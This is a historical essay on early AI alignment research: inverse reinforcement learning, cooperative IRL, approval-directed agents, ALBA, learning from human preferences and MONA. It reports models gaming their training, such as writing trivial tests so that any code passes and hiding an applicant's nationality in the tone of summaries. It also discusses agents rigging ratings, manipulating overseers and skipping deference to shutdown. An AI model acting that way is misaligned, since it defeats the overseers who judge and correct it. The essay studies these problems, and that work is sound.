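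Nearly 4,000 people attended NIPS, the field's main conference, that year, so even 50 researchers concerned about AI risk would have been little more than 1% of them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI, two organisations devoted to AI risk, at about $1 million each, enough for perhaps a few dozen staff between them. Machine learning researchers concerned about AI risk were therefore rare in their field, but they could have made up a substantial share of AI risk thinkers.

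## Stuart Russell and inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell was a machine learning researcher long before he warned the public about AI, and the method he later proposed for making it safe began as ordinary machine learning research. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked how an observer could infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behavior. The three-page paper, written for a conference on learning theory, cited research on why horses switch from a trot to a gallop, how songbirds learn to sing and how firms decide how many workers to hire. In each case, scientists can observe the behavior but not the reward behind it. A solution would also help engineers who wanted to teach machines by demonstration.

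### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for rewards that would make it the best one available. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out all the solutions for problems with a finite number of states, assuming that the observer sees the whole policy and knows where each action leads. Let $a_1$ stand for the action that the policy takes in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

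$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

Here $R$ is a column listing the reward in each state. $P_{a_1}$ is a table whose rows give, for each state, the probabilities of where action $a_1$ leads, and $P_a$ is the same table for the other action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.

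The inverse matrix equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so multiplying it by $R$ gives the total discounted reward expected from each state if the agent always follows the policy. The first bracket compares where the two actions lead. The condition means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy.

Suppose a person can be in the kitchen or the garden, can choose either for the next step, and always chooses the kitchen. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the rewards are $r_K$ and $r_G$, then

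$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R = \begin{pmatrix} 2r_K \\ r_K + r_G \end{pmatrix}$$

and both rows of the condition reduce to $r_K - r_G \geq 0$. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden satisfy this. So do 50 and 0, or 0 and −50. So do 0 and 0, which would mean that the person doesn't care where they are.

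A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality in any problem because it makes the left side zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) pointed out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward is useless because it makes every policy optimal. Excluding it doesn't help much. They showed that if any reward makes the observed policy strictly the best, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

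The ambiguity starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose the kitchen door jams while the person is in the garden, and repairing it carries a reward of −10. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, all the later steps in the kitchen together count as $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ step, so regaining access to the kitchen is worth $r_K - r_G$. A helper that had inferred rewards of 1 and 0 would leave the door jammed, while one that had inferred 50 and 0 would repair it, and the person's earlier behavior doesn't show which helper is right.

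The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the rules of thumb Ng and Russell used to choose among the candidate rewards. They limited how large the rewards could be and, within that limit, preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible. They also added a penalty for large rewards to keep the answer simple. In the kitchen example, a limit of 1 and a light penalty give 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the garden, so the person's apparent dislike of the garden comes entirely from the rules of thumb.

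Engineers could tolerate this ambiguity about the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single inferred reward with a probability for each possible one. The next year Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from GPS records on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. Inverse reinforcement learning had grown into a research area of its own by the time Arora and Doshi (2018) surveyed it. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated. AI risk thinkers were worried about machines that would do things no human had demonstrated, and for those machines it matters a great deal which reward is the true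 one.

### Russell's warnings, 2013 to 2015

Russell had expressed his concern in print by 2009, when the third edition of his textbook with Norvig explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He raised it with colleagues on 9 August 2013 (Future of Humanity Institute 2015), when he chaired a panel at a major AI conference in Beijing. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a recent president of the main American AI society; Joanna Bryson, who worked on AI ethics; Anders Sandberg of FHI; and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. In his slides for the panel, *The Future of AI*, Russell called success in AI the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". He asked whether the solutions would be technical or social, but proposed none in the slides.

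Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, described about 45 minutes of intense but cordial discussion, partly about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to get their act together as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Several of the speakers had wondered how many people would come on a Friday afternoon, but the hall was full. The turnout shows curiosity more than agreement, but it meant that an FHI researcher was arguing about existential risk in front of a large audience of AI researchers a year before *Superintelligence* came out.

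In April 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark published an article arguing that the long-term effects of AI depend on whether anyone can control it at all. Late that year, in a discussion of "the myth of AI" on the website Edge, Russell explained that a system often pushes anything its objective leaves out to an extreme value. For example, a car whose only objective is to arrive quickly might drive in a way that makes its passengers sick. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Cambridge research centre that he advised, reported his view that people should take the danger seriously even without proof that disaster will come. He called for AI provably aligned with human values, but did not say how to build it.

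According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell's answer came to him on the Paris metro in 2014. The earliest proposal with a firm date is his essay for Edge's annual question, which Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*, dates to January 2015. Russell's slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* also list inverse reinforcement learning, along with a cooperative version, as a route to value alignment. The slides are undated but cite an article from 2014. By June 2015 he had given a public lecture with the same title in Cambridge, which Krakovna (2015) recommended in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. He made the same case in interviews that year.

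Stuart Russell first publicly proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way to make AI safe about sixteen years after he invented it. That delay makes it a little more excusable that Yudkowsky hadn't heard of the method in October 2013, though it was his job to look for such things.

Russell's January essay describes a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot doesn't come to want coffee itself, because it is learning what its owner wants in order to help. Russell also proposed giving machines very broad initial beliefs about human values and making them averse to risk, so that they would ask people many questions before doing anything serious. He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that nobody knew how much more dangerous a small error about values would become in a more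 capable machine.

Russell thought learning human values need not be harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt and Amodei in 2013 that it was harder, because observing the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. Russell's design partly answers this argument by making the owner's values something the robot has beliefs about. The robot's fixed aim is to serve those values, whatever they are, and the owner's behaviour can correct its mistaken ideas about them. But the robot needs a rule for inferring values from behaviour, and if that rule is wrong and the robot never doubts it, no observation will correct it.

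Some deep learning researchers around David Krueger wrongly dismissed Russell as a figure from an older era of AI. He was not known for work on deep networks, but he had been publishing on machine learning since at least 1997 and had started a branch of it. His slides listed deep learning among the field's rapid advances.

### Inferring preferences from mistakes

Owain Evans, one of the few people Krueger says entered AI largely because of extinction risk, was already working on how people's irrationality affects inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers usually modelled human error as random noise, assuming that people mostly choose the best option and sometimes slip. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman objected that many errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, a program that treats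 errors as noise will infer that they want to smoke, because they make the same choice every time, though it may predict their behaviour very well.

Evans and colleagues simulated people who could make two kinds of error. The simulated people could have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop was open, and they could discount the future in a way that made them change their minds. If a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

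In their main example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café 24, the shop is four steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start the café looks better, at $24/7 \approx 3.4$ against $10/5 = 2$. At the shop door the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café only $24/3 = 8$. Alice is "naive" because she didn't foresee this change. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

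The program ran this reasoning backwards from Alice's walk. For many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, random error and type of planner, it calculated how likely each combination was to produce the walk and assigned it a probability accordingly. It inferred that either her behaviour was very random, or she was naive and liked the café more than the doughnuts, but not by too much.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, then saw Alice's or Beth's walk and rated four explanations for it. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Many supposed that the walker was mistaken about which shops were open, or preferred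 one doughnut shop to the other. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, although they had gone there less often. A version without the temptation model inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among the 50 people, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 people giving one answer each is about 14, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

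Human judges are a weak standard because people can misread each other, and Evans and colleagues named finding a better one as a priority. The streets had only a handful of places to eat, and the program contained no neural network. Still, it was working code, tested against data from people, on a problem that AI risk thinkers cared about. It appeared in December 2015 and could have been closer to deep learning. As The Gradient notes, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues had already used neural networks to represent rewards in inverse reinforcement learning in a July 2015 paper.

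### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The cooperative version in Russell's slides became a full theory in June 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), identified two faults in having a robot simply watch people and copy their reward. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee would want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximise the human's reward. Second, an expert who just gets on with the job is a poor teacher. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should show it where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long, even though this is a slow way to get a cup.

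"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the interaction between a human and a robot as a two-player game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden quantity $\theta$ that only the human knows. The human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so neither behavior has to be programmed. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depend only on the present state and the robot's current beliefs about $\theta$. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

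In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with no idea where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

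$$1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 \qquad 1 + 50 = 51$$

The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The best human strategy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The human therefore has a reason not to act as an expert would when the robot assumes it is watching an expert.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the robot watched someone move around a grid and then had to find its own way to the rewarding places. An expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A teacher also visited other good places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after watching the teacher. Both the expert and the teacher were algorithms, so the experiment shows how an ideal teacher would help but doesn't test whether people teach that way. The theory also assumes that the players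 can agree on their strategies in advance, which its developers called clearly infeasible.

Russell received a $342,727 grant for work on value alignment, according to *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016). He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. In a conference talk, Russell (2017) reduced the approach to three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them.

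In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that uncertainty about the objective would make machines more deferential. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The expected value of going ahead is $6 - 4 = 2$. If the robot first defers to the owner, who can switch it off and always judges correctly, the bad case is worth 0 and the expected value rises to 6. But if the owner judges wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case, deferring is worth only $6 - 10\varepsilon$, which is less than 2 when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4. A robot that rates its owner's judgment as poor enough will therefore go ahead without deferring. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if the plan is bad. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had given the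 example of a machine that drugs people because it is certain that inner satisfaction is what matters.

### If people are not rational

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on a model of how people's values lead to their behaviour. In the kitchen example, the person who always chooses the kitchen might love kitchens, or might love gardens and always do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and more observation won't show which is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved general versions of this point. Any method has to assume something about how rational people are, because this can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

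The assumption can also be too narrow. If someone walks back and forth between the kitchen and the garden all day, even though they could stay put, Ng and Russell's condition allows only equal rewards for the two places. They may be carrying out plates for lunch, but a reward that depends only on where they are can't represent that.

Ng and Russell had listed imperfect behaviour as an important problem for later research, and there have been several replies since. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve the cooperative game that no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational. Amin, Jiang and Singh had the machine act for a person in a series of different tasks. Whenever the machine surprised the person by doing worse than they would have, the person demonstrated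 what they wanted. This reduces the ambiguity, because new tasks can reveal preferences that earlier tasks did not. For example, whether the person pays for the door repair would show how much they like the kitchen.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that people's preferences can be easier to infer when they make yes-or-no decisions without full information. A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%, for example, must consider a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment, since $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$. An observer can infer this threshold from the doctor's decisions about borderline patients, but would learn nothing about it if every patient were obviously ill or obviously well. Under suitable conditions, the method can also work when the doctor's decisions aren't optimal. However, it recovers only a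 single trade-off between two kinds of mistake, which is a very small part of human values.

Other results are discouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of models of behaviour, even complete knowledge of how someone acts with one discount factor does not determine what would be best with another. A patient machine planning for an impatient person could therefore know everything about their behaviour and still choose badly. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected that machines would need humanlike concepts before they could learn ethical ones such as kindness. Her objection looks less serious now that language models can discuss kindness fluently, although a machine that can discuss kindness may still not be kind.

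Inverse reinforcement learning is now an established topic in robotics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's slides for a university course on robot learning, derives Ng and Russell's condition. The cooperative version has had more influence as a description of the goal than as a way of building machines. Paul Christiano told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that Russell's team had greatly clarified what researchers were aiming at, but no leading company appears to have built its main models as players in such a cooperative game. Companies do train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which also means fitting a reward to human choices. The usual formula assumes that people pick the better answer apart from random mistakes, an assumption Evans and colleagues criticised in 2015.

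## Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, 2014 to 2016

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the training of language models on human ratings, was a LessWrong regular. He had been active on the forum since 2010 and was doing significant research on AI safety by 2013, according to *What just happened?*, a critical history from 2026 whose writer joined OpenAI in 2021. He co-wrote several papers in MIRI's theoretical style. He was also a doctoral student at Berkeley in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. After finishing in 2017, he joined OpenAI, where he later ran the language model alignment team, as the podcaster Daniel Filan mentions when introducing him. Christiano clearly belonged to the early AI risk community, whereas Russell can be described as a machine learning professor who took up the concern later.

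### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In December 2014 Christiano wrote that most thinking about AI safety assumed machines with goals and asked how to make the goals agreeable to people. His alternative appears on Arbital, a website for explaining AI alignment, as *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A follow-up about a year later, *Abstract approval-direction*, compares this design with a goal-directed one:

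$$\text{goal-directed: } \max_a\, E[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,] \qquad\quad \text{approval-directed: } \max_a\, V(a)$$

Here $U$ is a utility function over outcomes, and $V(a)$ is how good the overseer would judge action $a$ to be, on reflection.

Suppose a museum uses an AI to recruit members. An honest newsletter would bring in 10, and a false warning that the museum is about to close would bring in 30. If $U$ counts new members, the goal-directed agent sends the warning. Hugh, the director, would rate the newsletter 0.8 and the warning 0.1, so Arthur sends the newsletter. The designers of the goal-directed agent could subtract points for lying, but they would have to think of lying and each other trick in advance, while Hugh only has to recognise a bad idea when he considers it.

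Arthur also differs from a reinforcement learner that receives Hugh's ratings as rewards. Suppose either of them could use one step to rig the ratings so that every later one is 1, and Hugh would rate that step 0. Over ten steps, the reinforcement learner would get 9 from rigging the ratings and 8 from honest steps rated 0.8 each. It therefore rigs them, much as Ring and Orseau's agent uses its delusion box. Arthur compares only the ratings of the actions available now, 0 for rigging and 0.8 for honest work, and so keeps working.

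The drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano answered that Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, perhaps with powerful computers and many assistants, so Hugh doesn't have to rate each move. Hugh could also judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of well-judged small decisions could add up to a player far better than Hugh.

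Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating needless caution only slightly below the best action. If he gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour has an expected rating of about 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

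### What the design was meant to avoid

An agent that ranks outcomes needs a standard for judging entire futures, which may last billions of years and be very strange to people today. Christiano thought judging one action was much less demanding. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the agent's choice without knowing where the diamond is, by judging which box is more likely to hold it given what the agent knows.

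The design also makes few of its makers' early choices permanent. A machine with the wrong goal may never correct it, and Christiano worried that a mistaken theory of decision-making or bad starting assumptions could be just as permanent. An approval-directed agent can change any of these if its overseer approves. Christiano also expected small mistakes to have mild effects. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do lazy work that people would soon notice, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the problem. This argument is convincing for carelessness, but less so for an overseer who is easily fooled, because the resulting work would look fine.

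Christiano used the same reasoning to give a simple answer to the shutdown problem. If Hugh would rate shutting down above carrying on, Arthur shuts down. Arthur has no separate goal that shutting down would frustrate, so the designers don't need the compensating utility that caused problems in *Corrigibility*. Christiano admitted that this answer passes the problem to the overseer, and that it doesn't explain how a machine could recognise that its own reasoning might be flawed.

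### A version that somebody could train

Christiano's first essay was only partly about machine learning. The easiest case he considered was a machine that could answer any question in English, which nobody had in 2014. The designers would ask it what Hugh would say about each action if he had a few hours to decide. Christiano was less comfortable with the case closest to deep learning, in which the machine has to work out what "approval" means from labelled examples. He also doubted that a search that judged possible agents only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed one. In notes he added later, apparently in 2016, he withdrew that doubt and said he now had in mind systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights.

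Approval-directed agents suited machine learning from the beginning because people can label actions. Christiano had recently written a program that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could also have prompted him for more labels when the model's predictions were uncertain.

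His later, concrete version assumes a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries to do well within one short episode and gains nothing from what happens afterwards. Each decision is an episode. The system usually just carries out the action the learner proposes. Occasionally, for example in 1% of decisions, it sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1, and the learner trains on these scores. The learner always chooses as if the operator will review the action, so the unreviewed decisions should be just as good.

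Christiano said that people could already write this code, which was unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI became more capable. He expected it to perform badly at first. Engineers can train a program to fly a drone by rewarding it for flying well, but his scheme would require the program to explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. His demanding standard for success was that an approval-directed agent should be able to do anything people could get a machine to do, without using many more resources, and in a way its operator would be happy with.

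Christiano's proposal is good evidence against the claim that AI risk thinkers wrote only about idealised learners. He proposed a system that somebody could train, though he had not yet trained one, and discussed which parts existing methods would handle badly.

### Act-based agents and ALBA

Christiano soon saw approval-directed agents as one of several similar designs. Others would imitate what the user would tell them to do, or infer what the user wants done in the short term. In an essay on Arbital he called them "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. He argued that such agents don't need a precise model of human values, because even a vague one implies that people do not want to be killed or manipulated. He compared good-enough behaviour to a massive crater around the ideal, where an agent that lands anywhere inside will ask its users what to do, and they can guide it from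 there.

Such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and Christiano considered this a fundamental drawback. Users would have to be roughly the machine's intellectual equals. He thought this was realistic because users could get help from other act-based agents and could take days to judge a decision that a machine made in seconds.

In 2016 he turned this into a procedure called ALBA. A person first trains a weak but fast agent by rating what it does. The person and many copies of that agent then act together as a slower but more capable overseer, which trains a stronger agent. The process repeats with copies of the stronger agent. For example, someone judging a 100-page contract could give one page to each of 100 copies, read their short reports, and reach a verdict in an hour. Verdicts like this could train a new agent to assess a whole contract at once, and 100 copies of the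 new agent could help someone judge 100 related contracts.

For ALBA to work, the person and the copies together must be more capable than one copy and still want what the person wants. The overseer must be able to find out what the new agent knows, and testers must look for rare situations in which an agent would do something terrible. Christiano wrote the scheme out as a program, *alba*, to make it precise, and ran it with mock-ups in place of real learning systems. In his notes to the code, he calls it theoretical and says it has "deal-breaking problems".

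### Objections and replies

Some safety researchers thought that the possibility of manipulation ruled out the approach. Although Arthur has no reason to rig later ratings, he has an incentive to propose actions whose descriptions mislead or pressure whoever reads them. Christiano hoped that slightly weaker agents, which the overseer already trusted, would expose such tricks. They could rebut a lie, but he recognised that a rebuttal would come too late if the description contained a threat or an attack on the overseer's computer. In an earlier version of his scheme, a less intelligent program filtered everything the overseer saw. He dropped the filter after realising that the stronger agents might communicate with it, which meant he could no longer rely on its being less intelligent. He remarked that this might be a bad omen.

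The agent may also know things that its overseer doesn't. In the contract example, a clause on page 12 might be ruinous only in combination with one on page 80, in which case 100 separate reports would miss the danger. Christiano called it a big open question whether people with AI assistants could understand enough to judge a more capable system. He thought any approach that trained machines on human judgments would face this question.

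Christiano was most concerned that goals might arise inside the agent. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and a program that predicts well might pursue its own goals while doing so. Christiano suggested applying the rule to Arthur's internal steps too, so that Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. This has to stop somewhere, because a program can't consult Hugh before moving each number in its memory, but Christiano pointed out that goal-directed machines also run on steps that nobody chose individually. He granted that agents selected for earning approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution did not make humans reliably maximise their number of descendants. His suggestion is about how to design an agent, so it offers little help if training produces the agent's internal workings and nobody can read them.

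Yudkowsky objected because he expected a machine that predicts people to learn something like "humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility", fill in the details slightly wrongly, and kill its users to get the highest predicted rating. Christiano was "not impressed", since it should be easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. Another reader, Ryan Carey, pointed out that most actions near a good one may be fine, but an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will seek out actions it mistakenly rates too highly. Carey's objection is harder to answer because it requires only a few errors among a very large number of possible actions.

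### How other researchers received it

Christiano later recalled that, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Since they did not expect the method to work at all, they weren't interested in its deeper difficulties. But his essays were well known among people who worked on AI risk. A LessWrong commenter wrote that Christiano's approach was the only alternative to MIRI's they could think of that anyone had developed to some extent. Taylor and colleagues cited him in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda.

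Jessica Taylor, who led that agenda, gave a mixed verdict after leaving MIRI. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), she said that Christiano, unlike others, had an actual strategy instead of a list of questions, and that ALBA had greatly improved her understanding of the problem. But she thought his approach rested on parts that were merely plausible and very hard to analyse mathematically. She also thought it covered only systems that get their abilities from learning, and so might miss those that work by logic or search. Christiano replied that learning was the most important part of powerful AI and the hardest to make safe. The progress of deep learning since then supports his decision to prioritise it.

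A post called *ALBA* made the more basic objection that calling an agent "aligned" means little without saying how capable it is. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary life, then fail in situations that only a more powerful agent could bring about. In the discussion of Taylor's post, Christiano answered that an aligned AI does not have to share people's considered values, as long as it is competent and helps them stay in control while they work those values out. When pressed on how anyone could be confident in reasoning they don't fully understand, he said he would happily use a toaster without a philosophical account of how its engineer had designed it. But an engineer who is less capable than the user, and whom the user has watched at work, is easier to trust than an opaque machine that may outthink its overseer.

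In May 2018 MIRI published a critique of ALBA and its successor, iterated amplification, with Christiano's replies. By then the disagreement had become more specific. Yudkowsky doubted that many safe agents working together would form a safe system, and *What just happened?* agrees that the scheme obscures the hard part, which is how the agents interact.

### Prosaic AI alignment

In November 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should plan for "prosaic AGI", which people could build by scaling up and adjusting known methods without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance of this above 10%. He thought such a system would most likely come from reinforcement learning, and that nobody knew how to align it. He imagined software that runs a company to maximize profit. At first it makes its shareholders rich, but as it becomes more capable, neither they nor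 the police can control it.

Legg and Karnofsky had suspected that safety work would be of little use until people knew what AGI would look like. Christiano replied that people might already know, and that ignorance of the details matters less than it seems. If the most likely of several designs has a one-in-three chance of being right, a researcher who bets on it wastes at most two thirds of the effort on average, so waiting to find out could make the work at most three times as efficient. Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano said that a strong argument for this would be very valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to change course.

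This essay came eight months after AlphaGo's victory, too late to count as foresight about deep learning, but it explains why Christiano spent the next few years working on neural networks.

### Learning from human preferences

At OpenAI, Christiano considered having a program supply ratings to test whether a system could learn from a practical number of them. Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use people instead. The resulting paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, appeared in June 2017. Legg and Amodei were also among its six authors, so at least four of the six had been concerned about AI risk before 2016.

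People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to give each moment a reward that would explain their choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the basic formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the person will choose the first is about 73%. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the network to narrow or reverse the gap. Meanwhile, a second network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and its latest behaviour supplies new clips.

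With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, without access to the real reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human ratings it failed to beat the first level of Qbert. But it also learned behaviors for which nobody had written a reward, such as backflips by a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

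In one test that illustrated Carey's objection, a program that knew the real reward compared the clips in place of people. When it made all its comparisons at the start of training, the agent could exploit gaps in what the first network had learned. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Making comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this, as Christiano had hoped it would for his approval-directed agents, but real overseers may not always notice a problem so easily.

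### Influence and resemblance

By his own account, Christiano worked on human feedback because he was concerned about AI risk. Since at least 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, and wanted a working one so that other researchers would see why the harder problems mattered.

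The technique came mostly from earlier machine learning research, which Christiano and colleagues credited. This included TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from human ratings, and work by Riad Akrour and colleagues that followed the same basic approach on much simpler tasks. The paper cited Bostrom, Russell, and Amodei and colleagues on the danger of machines with the wrong objectives, but not Christiano's essays on approval. Its agent isn't approval-directed either. It maximises the sum of predicted rewards, so unlike Arthur, it will accept a badly rated step now for better ones later.

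The method then spread to language models. A trial in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, but Geoffrey Irving started a larger project at OpenAI in 2018, and Christiano later took over the team. Their work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and contributed to ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics complain that the work sped up AI development. Christiano thinks that somebody would eventually have trained models on human feedback.

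A chatbot trained in this way is closer to Arthur than the Atari player was, at least when it gets one rating per complete answer and has no later ratings to plan for. It also has Arthur's weakness, because it can earn a high rating by telling people what they want to hear. The resemblance doesn't show that Christiano's essays shaped the design, since the obvious way to rate a chatbot is one answer at a time.

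*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, has a clearer connection to the essays. It cites the 2014 proposal as having "a similar conceptual target" to its own, and it turns that target into a training method and tests it. The agent learns only from the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. The new method prevented this. It lowered the model's measured score, but the model's code did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

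The overseer had to judge the plan without considering how it turned out. In another test, a model summarised loan applications and was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from the summaries, the first model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Even with proper approval, the method can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and it rules out brilliant plans that no overseer would have recognised as good. Farquhar and colleagues cited AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, but thought that much more capable ones might need it.

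## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, open letter and research grants

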